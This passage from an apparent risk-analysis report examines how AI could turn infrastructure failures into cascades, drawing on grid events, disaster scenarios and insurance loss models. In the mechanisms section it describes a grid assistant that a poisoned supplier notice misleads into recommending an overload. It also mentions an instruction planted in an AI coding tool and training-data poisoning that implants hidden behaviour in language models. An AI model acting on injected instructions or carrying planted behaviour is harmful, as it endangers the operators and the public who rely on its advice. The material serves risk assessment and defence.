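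Adoption surveys do not measure how much operators already depend on AI, which is harder to establish than whether they use it. A utility may use AI every day and still be able to manage without it for a week. It could test this by switching its AI tools off during an exercise.

### Five mechanisms and an invented accident

Thapa and colleagues group the ways AI changes the risk to infrastructure into five mechanisms, and illustrate them with the grid assistant mentioned earlier. They invented the example, so it is evidence that such an accident is conceivable but not that it is likely.

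The assistant passes the documents it looks up to a language model, so someone who changes a document can change the answer without touching the model. Suppose an attacker alters a supplier's notice so that it overstates the safe limit for a power line. When another line is out of service, the assistant recommends switching more power onto the line with the false limit. The advice follows the usual procedure, so the operator accepts it. The line overloads and disconnects, which puts more load on neighbouring lines. Other software uses the same false limit, so the operator's screens indicate that the line should have carried the load. The utility and the supplier then lose time working out whose system is at fault.

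| Mechanism | Role in the example | Nearest evidence from real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence: AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities | AI helps the attacker write a convincing notice | Attackers have used AI for much of the work in a spying campaign |
| Infiltration pathways: bad data or software enters through suppliers | The false notice reaches the assistant | In 2025 an attacker put an instruction to delete files into a released version of Amazon's AI coding assistant; Amazon reported no damage to customers |
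| Cross-system propagation: errors spread through shared data and models | Other tools use the same false limit | Conventional programs at AWS spread an error in 2025, but there is no well-documented AI case |
| Control authority: people lose effective control | The operator accepts the advice | Before the 2003 North American blackout, operators did not know that their alarm software had failed |
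| Response capacity: organisations cannot diagnose and recover in time | Nobody knows who should fix the fault | Many grid companies lacked adequate procedures for data-centre loads in 2025 |

The real cases support each mechanism separately, but most come from outside infrastructure or do not involve AI, and none combines all five mechanisms. Laboratory evidence is stronger for some steps. Mukkamala describes an experiment in which researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes found that adding 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. The behaviour was narrow, and this attack differs from altering a document that an assistant looks up.

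The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) claims that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from industry, government and security companies. The participants may know of attacks that victims have kept secret, but they are not a random sample, and the security companies among them gain from such claims.

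The small number of published AI failures is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Operators have to report large outages, but they may record which breaker opened without mentioning that an AI tool recommended opening it. Staff may also use AI tools without permission, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. In that case, even the operator might not know that AI was involved.

### Sensible controllers that make trouble together

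A system can also become unstable without an attacker or a faulty component. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well.

Suppose that the voltage in a neighbourhood is 10 volts too high, and a controller corrects 80% of any error it measures. It lowers the voltage by 8 volts, then by 1.6 of the remaining 2, and the error soon disappears. If three such controllers act at the same time without coordinating, they lower the voltage by 24 volts, which leaves it 14 too low. They then raise it by 33.6 volts, which leaves it 19.6 too high, and the swings keep growing.

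If n controllers each correct a fraction g of the error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ng. The error shrinks only if ng is below 2. With g at 0.8, one or two controllers are stable, but three are not. Testing each controller alone would not reveal the instability. Engineers can prevent it by letting one controller act at a time or by making each correction smaller, but both require knowing how many controllers there are.

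Controllers can also interfere with one another through prices. The smart-grid scenario in Darius and colleagues includes trading agents that herd, meaning they all buy or sell at once. If 1,000 home-battery programs use the same forecast of cheap power at 2 am, they may all start charging then and create a new peak in demand. The scenario is hypothetical, and real markets have features that dampen such swings, including differences between users.

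Germany had a problem of this type with very simple controllers. Its rules once required rooftop solar systems to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. Too much generation raises the frequency, so the rule was sensible when there were few of these systems. Once there were hundreds of thousands, it could have removed many power stations' worth of generation at once. From 2012 the government had owners change the settings on more than 300,000 systems, before the rule could cause a blackout. AI controllers could be harder to correct, because their behaviour may not come from a single setting that an engineer can look up.

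### When data centres leave the grid

Data centres have already responded to disturbances in this way, each protecting itself and together disturbing the grid. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* summarises an investigation of one case by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. At 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a fifteenth of a second, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

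Data centres use batteries to keep their computers running through such dips. Many had controls that counted the dips and moved the whole site to backup power after three in a minute. According to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026), about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, as much as one or two large power stations produce. All of it came from data centres, and no utility had disconnected them.

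#### Why losing demand is dangerous

Power stations cannot reduce their output instantly, so when demand drops suddenly, the surplus energy speeds up their spinning generators and raises the grid's frequency. The frequency initially rises at a rate of f × ΔP / (2E), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost demand and E the energy stored in the spinning machines. On a 60-hertz grid whose machines store 240,000 megawatt-seconds, a loss of 3,000 MW raises the frequency by 0.375 hertz in the first second if nothing counteracts it. With ten times as much stored energy, the rise would be a tenth as large. If the frequency climbs too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which can turn the surplus into a shortage.

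Voltage is a more local problem. Heavy current through a line lowers the voltage at the far end, so utilities install capacitors to raise it. When demand disappears, the voltage no longer drops, but the capacitors keep raising it. In 2024 the voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators had to switch capacitors off. High voltage can damage equipment or make it disconnect, as happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

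#### The larger loss of July 2026

A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 am that day led data centres to move about 3,800 MW to backup power, the largest such loss of demand PJM has had (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

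| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | Lightning protection device | Mechanical failure on a line |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency (normal is 60 hertz) | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |

The loss came in two waves. PJM puts the first at 2,970 MW. According to the American Public Power Association, this raised the voltage, which set off the second. The second wave was therefore a small cascade, removing about 800 MW, or 0.27 MW for each megawatt lost in the first. This ratio resembles r in the branching model, but it comes from one event and compares megawatts instead of failures.

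PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, according to Wharton, when the rules allow 30. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) also reports PJM's statement that the event did not affect reliability. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand, the two events suggest that a half-hertz rise on this grid would take a loss of roughly 16,000 to 21,000 MW. Smaller grids can tolerate only smaller losses. ERCOT, which runs the separate Texas grid, has calculated that its frequency could rise above 60.4 hertz if it lost more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once, and the first wave in Virginia was larger than that.

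#### What grid operators do not know

Planners' current studies had not predicted these losses, according to a notice from NERC (2026). SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC looked at 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. That 77% would not necessarily disconnect, but planners cannot say how large the next loss might be without knowing how it would behave.

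NERC issued an alert at its highest level on 4 May 2026, 11 weeks before the largest loss. In the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid companies to take seven actions, including improving models, installing fault recorders and testing new data centres at voltages at least 10% above and below normal. Such a test could reveal sites that disconnect when the voltage rises, as happened in the second wave of July 2026, but it would not reproduce dips as deep as those of 2024. Companies must report what they have done but face no penalty for doing nothing. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November.

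NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also warns of large swings in demand within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. Training an AI model can cause such swings, because thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results.

AI is not the only cause of these problems. NERC's category of "computational load" includes cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, and the accounts of the Virginia events do not separate out AI. In ERCOT's list of similar losses in Texas, published by NERC (2026), at least three involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that rules should not single out one industry. The Texas cases partly support this view, although no factory has disconnected 3,000 MW of load at once.

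AI contributes mainly by making the loads larger and adding them faster. Demand forecasts that NERC collected suggest that large loads could grow by as much as 300,000 MW between 2028 and 2030, but developers do not build every project they propose. Of the 22,909 MW that had at least passed ERCOT's planning studies by February 2026, only a quarter was operating. Sudden losses also need not grow in proportion to the load. If new data centres can stay connected through a short voltage dip, a grid could have twice as many and lose less demand after a fault than Virginia did in July.

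## Scenario studies of how disruption could become catastrophe

PJM rebalanced its grid nine minutes after its largest sudden loss of demand, and Spain and Portugal had power again within a day. A failure would have to last far longer and reach far more people to become a global catastrophe. Scenario studies describe step by step how that might happen.

Studies set different thresholds for a catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) uses the death of about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people today. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order.

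### Five conditions

Five conditions would probably have to hold for an infrastructure failure to kill 800 million people. It would have to hit many regions at once, because otherwise the unaffected ones could send help. It would have to spread from electricity or communications to water, food, transport and health care. Fallbacks such as generators and manual controls would have to fail. The disruption would have to outlast stocks of food, clean water, fuel and medicine. People would have to lose the means of repair, including spare parts, skilled workers and a way to coordinate them.

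Real failures have met some of these conditions but never all of them at once. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached computers around the world in just over an hour, but staff could still repair them. The Iberian blackout stopped trains and phones, but it ended before most supplies ran low.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that barriers at several points can stop severe disruption from becoming a catastrophe. Developers can test an AI system and limit what it can reach, governments can restrict its use, and operators can interrupt it once something goes wrong. If all of these fail, surviving people, knowledge and equipment may still allow a recovery. Each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. For example, a simulation of how failures spread between networks does not show whether the survivors could rebuild.

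According to the analysis, a barrier can also fail while it still seems to be in place. A society may keep its engineers and equipment but lose the ability to organise them. An operator may have the authority to switch off a dangerous AI system but no other way to run an essential service. The operator may also switch it off too late, after other people and programs have already acted on its output.

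These barriers can fail together if they share a weakness. Suppose each of the five conditions has a 1 in 5 chance of being met in a crisis. If the conditions are independent, all five are met in one crisis out of 3,125. If meeting the first makes each of the others 80% likely, all five are met in about one crisis out of 12.

### A month without power

Suppose an attack shuts down the grid across a region of 50 million people and damages dozens of large transformers, while jamming disrupts satellite timing. No such attack has happened, but there is evidence about most of the steps that would follow.

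On the first day, trains stop and phone masts fail as their batteries run out. Engineers try to restart the grid with power from neighbouring regions and hydroelectric plants, which worked in Spain and Portugal. The loss of satellite timing would slow them down but probably not stop them, because they can safely join two parts of a grid by comparing the voltages on either side of a switch, which does not require satellite time. The damaged transformers are a bigger obstacle, because outside power may have no other route to customers.

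During the first week, generator fuel becomes the main worry. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects them to plan for 96 hours without outside support. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, but these help a hospital only if someone can pump and deliver the fuel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a loop in which poor communications delay repairs, which prolongs the communications failure. Emergency radios and fuel deliveries arranged in advance could break that loop.

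The best evidence about the weeks after infrastructure fails comes from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 households. By the end of the year, the average household had spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. The survey implied about 4,600 extra deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 800 to 8,500. Families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. A later study for the island's government estimated 2,975 extra deaths over a slightly longer period.

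Both estimates are close to one death per thousand people. At that rate, a region of 50 million would have about 50,000 deaths, a thousand times California's threshold but far below Chin's several million. The rate may be too high for a cyberattack, because the hurricane itself killed some of the victims. It may be too low for a much larger region, because Puerto Rico received supplies from the mainland United States.

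By the end of the month, even caesium clocks would have drifted too far for most 5G masts, though not for the grid's phasor measurements. Technicians could correct the clocks by bringing in an accurate one or using a timing signal sent over a cable.

After that, recovery depends largely on spare parts. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2024 that buyers of large transformers waited 80 to 210 weeks for delivery. Grid owners keep some spares, and they can ration electricity or route it around damaged equipment, so most customers would not have to wait that long for power.

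*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND, uses a severe solar storm to show where people could intervene. Control systems could protect the grid's equipment by switching the grid off when a warning arrives. Stockpiled transformers and small local grids would limit the damage, and stockpiled food would support people during repairs. An attacker would not give the warning needed for the switch-off, but the stockpiles would be just as useful after a cyberattack.

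### From one region to the world

A month-long regional blackout could therefore be a national disaster but fall far short of a global catastrophe, which would require similar losses on several continents and probably a collapse in food production. In its overview *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after disasters, considers it unlikely that even a solar storm like that of 1859 would directly cause a catastrophic loss of infrastructure worldwide. It expects widespread but temporary power cuts, which could have further consequences.

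In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024), some of them from ALLFED, estimated how a worldwide loss of infrastructure would affect crop yields. In the first year, while farmers rationed the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those supplies ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal.

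Whether people starved would depend on more than yields. The world's cereal stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use, and about a third of cereals go to animals. Together, these could in theory cover the first year's loss, but people would have to move the grain between countries without reliable ports, phones or payments, and governments might refuse to sell it. Martin and Anderson (2012), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, calculated that governments' efforts to shield their own markets accounted for about 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008.

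The start of this scenario is its weakest part. The yield estimates assume that infrastructure has already failed worldwide and stays down for more than a year, so they are not evidence that a cyberattack could cause such a loss. An attack would have to work on grids with different equipment and software, and keep them down despite repair crews in every country.

The rice example also shows that assessing the risk takes more than a list of hazards, the events that set off a disaster. Vulnerability determines how much harm a given hazard does to a society. Amplification is the process by which the harm grows well beyond the direct impact, as when export bans turn a poor harvest into a price crisis. A risk can also be latent, meaning it stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if a water company removes its manual valves because automatic control works well, customers notice no difference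 until the automation fails for a month.

Connections between countries, like the links in the sandpile model, can absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Separate shocks can also combine. In an example from ALLFED, locust swarms struck parts of Africa and Asia while COVID-19 restrictions kept workers from moving, and the two together strained food supplies far more than either would have alone.

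### Slow damage before a sudden collapse

The blackout scenario begins with a large shock. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to "decisive" catastrophes of this kind, which are caused by one abrupt event, usually the act of an extremely capable AI. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI gradually wear down a society's resilience until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She sets a very high threshold for such a collapse, which must mean human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive.

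The same logic applies to smaller disasters. A grid company that starts with 20 spare transformers, uses four a year and can buy only three will have five left after 15 years. A storm that destroys ten transformers would then leave customers without power until new ones arrive. The storm would look like the cause, although the company could have coped with it before its reserves ran down.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) develops the related idea of structural risk, which arises from how AI and social institutions change each other rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Such risk includes harmful feedback between the two. For example, utilities under pressure to cut costs might replace staff with AI, then need even more AI because few people are left who can do the work.

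Chin suggests the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading had spread through financial markets over several years before one large sell order and the reactions of trading programs briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, so the case supports the idea that a slow build-up can end in sudden failure, but not that the failure would be irreversible.

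Small failures can also make a system stronger. Microsoft planned smaller failure zones after its outage, and Germany changed the settings on its solar panels before they could cause a blackout. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it and learn from it. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the threshold at which resilience fails, so her account does not yet predict when a collapse would occur. Still, parts of it are testable. If similar outages took longer to repair each year, or fewer staff could run equipment by hand, that would be evidence of declining resilience before any collapse.

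### Assessing risk without a single number

RAND carried out its assessment because of the 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate such a study. In it, Willis and colleagues examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They give approximate frequencies for some natural hazards but call the likelihood for AI deeply uncertain.

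They give two reasons for not making probabilities the centre of the assessment. First, the evidence for many of the estimates is too thin, and asking experts would not solve this for very new or poorly understood risks. Second, the six hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by one number would hide more than it revealed. Supervolcanoes have a geological record, for example, while the risk from AI depends on decisions people have not yet made.

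Instead, they describe how each risk could unfold and how good the evidence is for each part. They have high confidence that people can recover from events below the level of a catastrophe, and medium confidence in what is known about recovery from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples. They have low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilisation. Low confidence means that better evidence could easily change the assessment in either direction, and they point out that it is different from low probability.

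This approach is useful for infrastructure because it separates steps that engineers understand, such as a transformer failure, from those that nobody can predict well, such as how governments would share food. But the assessment focuses on the direct effects of each hazard, while in a cascade most of the harm may be indirect. It also treats planning for response and recovery as inapplicable to AI because the possible pathways are too uncertain. That seems too strong, since a town without power needs water and food whether the cause was a storm, a bad update or an AI-driven attack.

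The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) offers a simpler framework, based on workshops with more than 300 people. It defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and argues that AI could raise all three. AI could give attackers better tools, make infrastructure harder to understand and leave less time to respond. If each change raised the corresponding factor by 25%, the risk would almost double.

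Under the formula, halving the harm halves the risk if the other factors stay the same, so limiting the consequences helps even when nobody can estimate the threat. However, the factors can overlap. The Federation of American Scientists notes that poor oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that could turn the system into a threat. It also advises policymakers to ask whether evidence that could change their minds will arrive before the harm is locked in. Records of small failures could arrive in time, but direct evidence of how a global collapse unfolds would come too late.

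### Why a good story can mislead

Adding details to a story can make it seem more probable, even though it becomes less probable because more things have to be true. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated this with two groups of people. One group estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. The other estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake, although the first category includes the second. Describing a month-long blackout day by day could likewise make it seem more probable to readers.

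Scenarios can also make the total risk seem too low by leaving out paths that nobody has imagined. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that share should have risen to about 47% but rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

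Chin acknowledges that each of his pathways is only one scenario and that he may have missed others. His cyber pathway runs from a capable AI model through an attacker to damaged infrastructure. He classifies it as linear, and so gives little weight to the interactions between systems that have made real outages hard to foresee. For example, before November 2026, a scenario writer would have had little reason to think that a router at a remote radio site in Arkansas could halt departures across the United States.

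## Estimates of probability and loss

Most disaster scenarios do not include a probability, and RAND had reasons not to centre its assessment on one. But an insurer needs a probability to set a price, and an investor who ignores a risk is in effect treating its probability as zero. Analysts therefore estimate probabilities by extrapolating from smaller losses, building models or asking people.

### Why the average loss misleads

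In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare and very large events make up much of the total loss. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss m and an exponent a. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, so a smaller exponent makes huge losses more common. The mean loss is a·m/(a − 1), which is 2m when a is 2 and 11m when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The median rises only from 1.4m to 1.9m as a falls from 2 to 1.1, so typical losses are little indication of how large the mean is.

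When a is 1.1, half the expected loss comes from events more than about 1,000 times the minimum. Only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. An insurer with records of 200 losses has a 91% chance of never having seen one, and the average of its recorded losses will probably be much lower than the expected loss.

Real losses are finite, so an infinite mean implies that the actual average depends on the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 0.7, the mean is about 24m if losses are capped at 1,000m, and about 208m if they are capped at 1,000,000m. An insurer can set the cap by limiting what it pays, but a society cannot cap its own losses this way.

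Studies of data breaches have found exponents in this range. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities stolen per breach. The exponent for financial losses is different because larger breaches cost less per record. The data scientist Jay Jacobs found in 2014 that cost rises with roughly the 0.76 power of the number of records, so a breach ten times as large costs about six times as much. Dividing 0.7 by 0.76 gives an exponent of about 0.9 for financial losses, which still implies an infinite mean, although Jacobs's data contained no very large breaches.

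Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, fitted a different curve, the lognormal, which also allows very large breaches but always has a finite mean. They found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade. Two curves can fit most of the data about equally well but imply very different probabilities for the largest events, where there are few data to decide between them.

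The largest breaches can also be missing from the data. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) used breaches up to 2015 to estimate that the largest possible breach would expose about 200 million records, and they expected this maximum to grow by half in five years. By the end of 2016, Yahoo had disclosed one breach of 500 million accounts and another of a billion, a figure it later raised to three billion. Both breaches happened by 2014, within the period the study covered.

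Past data are less useful for estimating risk when attackers change. Wheatley and colleagues found that the exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so a single value for the whole period would have been wrong for most of it. If AI now lets less skilled people carry out attacks that used to take experts weeks, records from before 2026 describe a different population of attackers. Unlike storms, attackers also respond to stronger defences by looking for another way in.

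### How an insurer models a catastrophe

Insurers faced a similar shortage of data for hurricanes, so they built catastrophe models. Such a model starts with an event set, a list of thousands of possible disasters, each with a yearly probability. It also uses exposure, meaning what the insurer covers and where, and vulnerability, the share of its value that each covered item would lose in a given event. The model calculates the loss from each event by multiplying each item's value by the share lost and adding up the results.

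The invented example below applies the method to an insurer that covers 1,000 firms, each earning $2 million a day.

| Event | Yearly chance | Firms affected | Income lost while it lasts | Loss from the event | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service fails for a day | 1 in 10 | 400 | 50% | $400 million | $40 million |
| A faulty update disrupts firms for three days | 1 in 20 | 200 | 80% | $960 million | $48 million |
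| An attack through shared software disrupts firms for 20 days | 1 in 200 | 600 | 70% | $16.8 billion | $84 million |

The average total is $172 million a year, and nearly half of it comes from the event the insurer knows least about. If the chance of that attack were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 200, the average would rise to $424 million.

Hurricane modellers can take probabilities from more than a century of storm records and vulnerabilities from engineering and past claims. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, the modelling company AIR estimated within hours that insurers could lose more than $13 billion. Many insurers did not believe the estimate, but insured losses came to about $15.5 billion. Cyber models have not been tested against a loss this large. The costliest known cyberattack, NotPetya in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate, and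 its victims were only partly insured.

### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

The best-known estimate of a much larger loss comes from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In their scenario, a cyberattack disables a major payment system used by financial firms, so businesses around the world cannot make or receive payments. The world loses $3.5 trillion of output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports that the calculation covers 107 countries and three levels of severity.

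*Counting the economic cost*, published by Lloyd's, estimates that the least severe version of the attack would cost $2.3 trillion and has a yearly probability of 1 in 30. The most severe would cost $16 trillion and has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Lloyd's describes the $3.5 trillion as the average of the three versions. A plain average would be at least $6.9 trillion, even if the middle version were no worse than the mildest, so the $3.5 trillion must give more weight to the milder versions. Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which implies a 4% probability that some version of the attack happens.

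If the two published probabilities are the chances of a loss at least as large as the one stated, they imply a Pareto exponent of about 1.8, a much thinner tail than the breach studies found. With an exponent of 1 and the same starting point, a $16 trillion loss would occur about once in 210 years instead of once in 1,000. The choice of tail therefore matters about as much as any assumption Lloyd's made about payments.

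The scenario assumes that most of the damage comes in the first year and that the economy has fully recovered by the third. Lloyd's concedes that most payment companies run their own software, with few parts in common, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could have such wide effects. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's as acknowledging that such attacks "have never been seen". Since 2023, AI may have weakened the protection this variety of software provides by making it easier to attack many different systems at once, but Lloyd's published its probabilities before there were models that could do this.

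World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, so the average loss is around 0.7% of five years' output and the worst case about 3%. Losses of this size would be severe economic shocks and are thousands of times California's $1 billion threshold. However, lost output doesn't measure deaths, and a downturn followed by recovery within three years is not an economic collapse.

Insurance would cover little of the $3.5 trillion that a major cyber attack could cost the global economy. According to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023), insurers worldwide collected about $9.2 billion in cyber premiums in 2022, which is less than 0.3% of that loss. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has also required cyber policies to exclude any attack by one state that seriously impairs another's ability to function. Future claims data will therefore be least useful for estimating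 the risk of catastrophic attacks.

#### The IMF on extreme losses

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases its estimates on the losses of individual firms. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) reported that the IMF's 2024 study found a rising risk of extreme cyber losses. The IMF put the size of such losses at $2.5 billion, more than four times the 2017 level. A loss of that size could ruin a medium-sized bank, but it is about a thousandth of the loss in Lloyd's mildest scenario.

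The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) explains how losses at firms could grow into a financial crisis. AI makes it more likely that attackers find and use the same flaw at many institutions at once. When a bank cannot send payments, others run short of cash and sell assets, which lowers prices and weakens banks that nobody attacked. The IMF concludes that extreme losses could strain funding, raise doubts about solvency and disrupt markets, but it does not estimate the probability or total cost. For now, few people have access to the most capable models, and the specialised software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source code, but the IMF expects both protections to erode quickly.

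Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, cite failures of the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the European Central Bank's in February 2025 as evidence that technical problems can affect core markets. Neither failure was caused by an attack, and both systems were running again within a day. The failures support the first step of the IMF's argument, that payments can stop, but not its later steps.

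### Putting prices on imagined disasters

Loss records cannot be used to estimate the risk of kinds of disaster that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group should write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each.

The idea builds on a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, with the street corner, weight of explosive and wind direction all specified. That exercise asks mainly for losses, but Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for the probability, which is harder to estimate.

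In the paper's procedure, an agency writes a scenario and sends it to the underwriters, who also take account of any real events in the meantime. The agency combines their answers into a revised estimate of the risk, publishes it with the scenario, and starts again. Each round brings in some events that nobody had imagined before. The procedure is meant to overcome what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

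As in a catastrophe model, analysts can add up the expected losses from different scenarios, but only if the scenarios do not overlap. For example, analysts might count some disasters twice if two scenarios involve faulty updates from the same supplier.

The paper's mathematics assumes a finite mean loss, which exponents below 1 call into question. A more practical difficulty is deciding how specific the scenarios should be. The chance of a particular bomb exploding on a particular corner is almost zero, so underwriters have to price a class of similar events, and two underwriters may define that class differently. Tversky and Kahneman found that detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues instead expect that pricing a fully worked-out story will restrain excessive pessimism. Researchers could test this by giving some underwriters a detailed version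 of a scenario and others a one-line version.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each of which breaks one type of attack into steps. Each model calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm per success. Human experts, and language models playing experts, then estimate how much an AI system with a given score on hacking tests would raise each factor.

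This makes the reasoning easy to check, because a critic can dispute one factor without rejecting the rest. But the errors also multiply. If each of the four factors could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of about four. If all four err in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 16. The link to test scores has also weakened. Adrian and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, one of the two tests in the models. An AI model with a perfect score can become more dangerous without any change in the estimate.

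### When the estimate itself is wrong

A very low probability deserves particular suspicion, for a reason that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total risk is

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

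The true probability is about 11 times the model's estimate, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of error. Refining the model until it gives one in a billion would lower the total only to about ten in a million. An independent check that cut the chance of error to 0.1% would lower the total to two in a million, so checking is now a better use of effort than refining the model.

Ord and colleagues give the example of an American hydrogen bomb whose designers wrongly assumed in 1954 that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. As a result, the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Making the rest of their calculation more precise would not have corrected this error.

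The weak point of the argument is its assumed risk of one in a thousand if the model is wrong, which is itself a guess. If that risk were one in 100,000, the total would be 1.1 in a million, close to the original estimate. The argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust a claim of one in a million, but no reliable number to replace it. It can also lower an estimate. If a forecaster puts a risk at one in three, but there is an even chance that the analysis is unsound and the real risk is 3%, the total is 18%.

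### Forecasts of very different things

Attar and Habib write in their paper for Bridgewater that the firm is managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year of November 2026. They do not explain in the paper's summary how large such an attack would be or how they arrived at the number. It may be higher than their best guess, because an investor can sensibly prepare for a higher probability than it believes if being unprepared would cost more than overpreparing. Lloyd's put the probability of its mildest scenario, which would cost the world $2.3 trillion, at 1 in 30 a year. That is ten times lower, but an attack could destabilise an economy with a smaller global loss.

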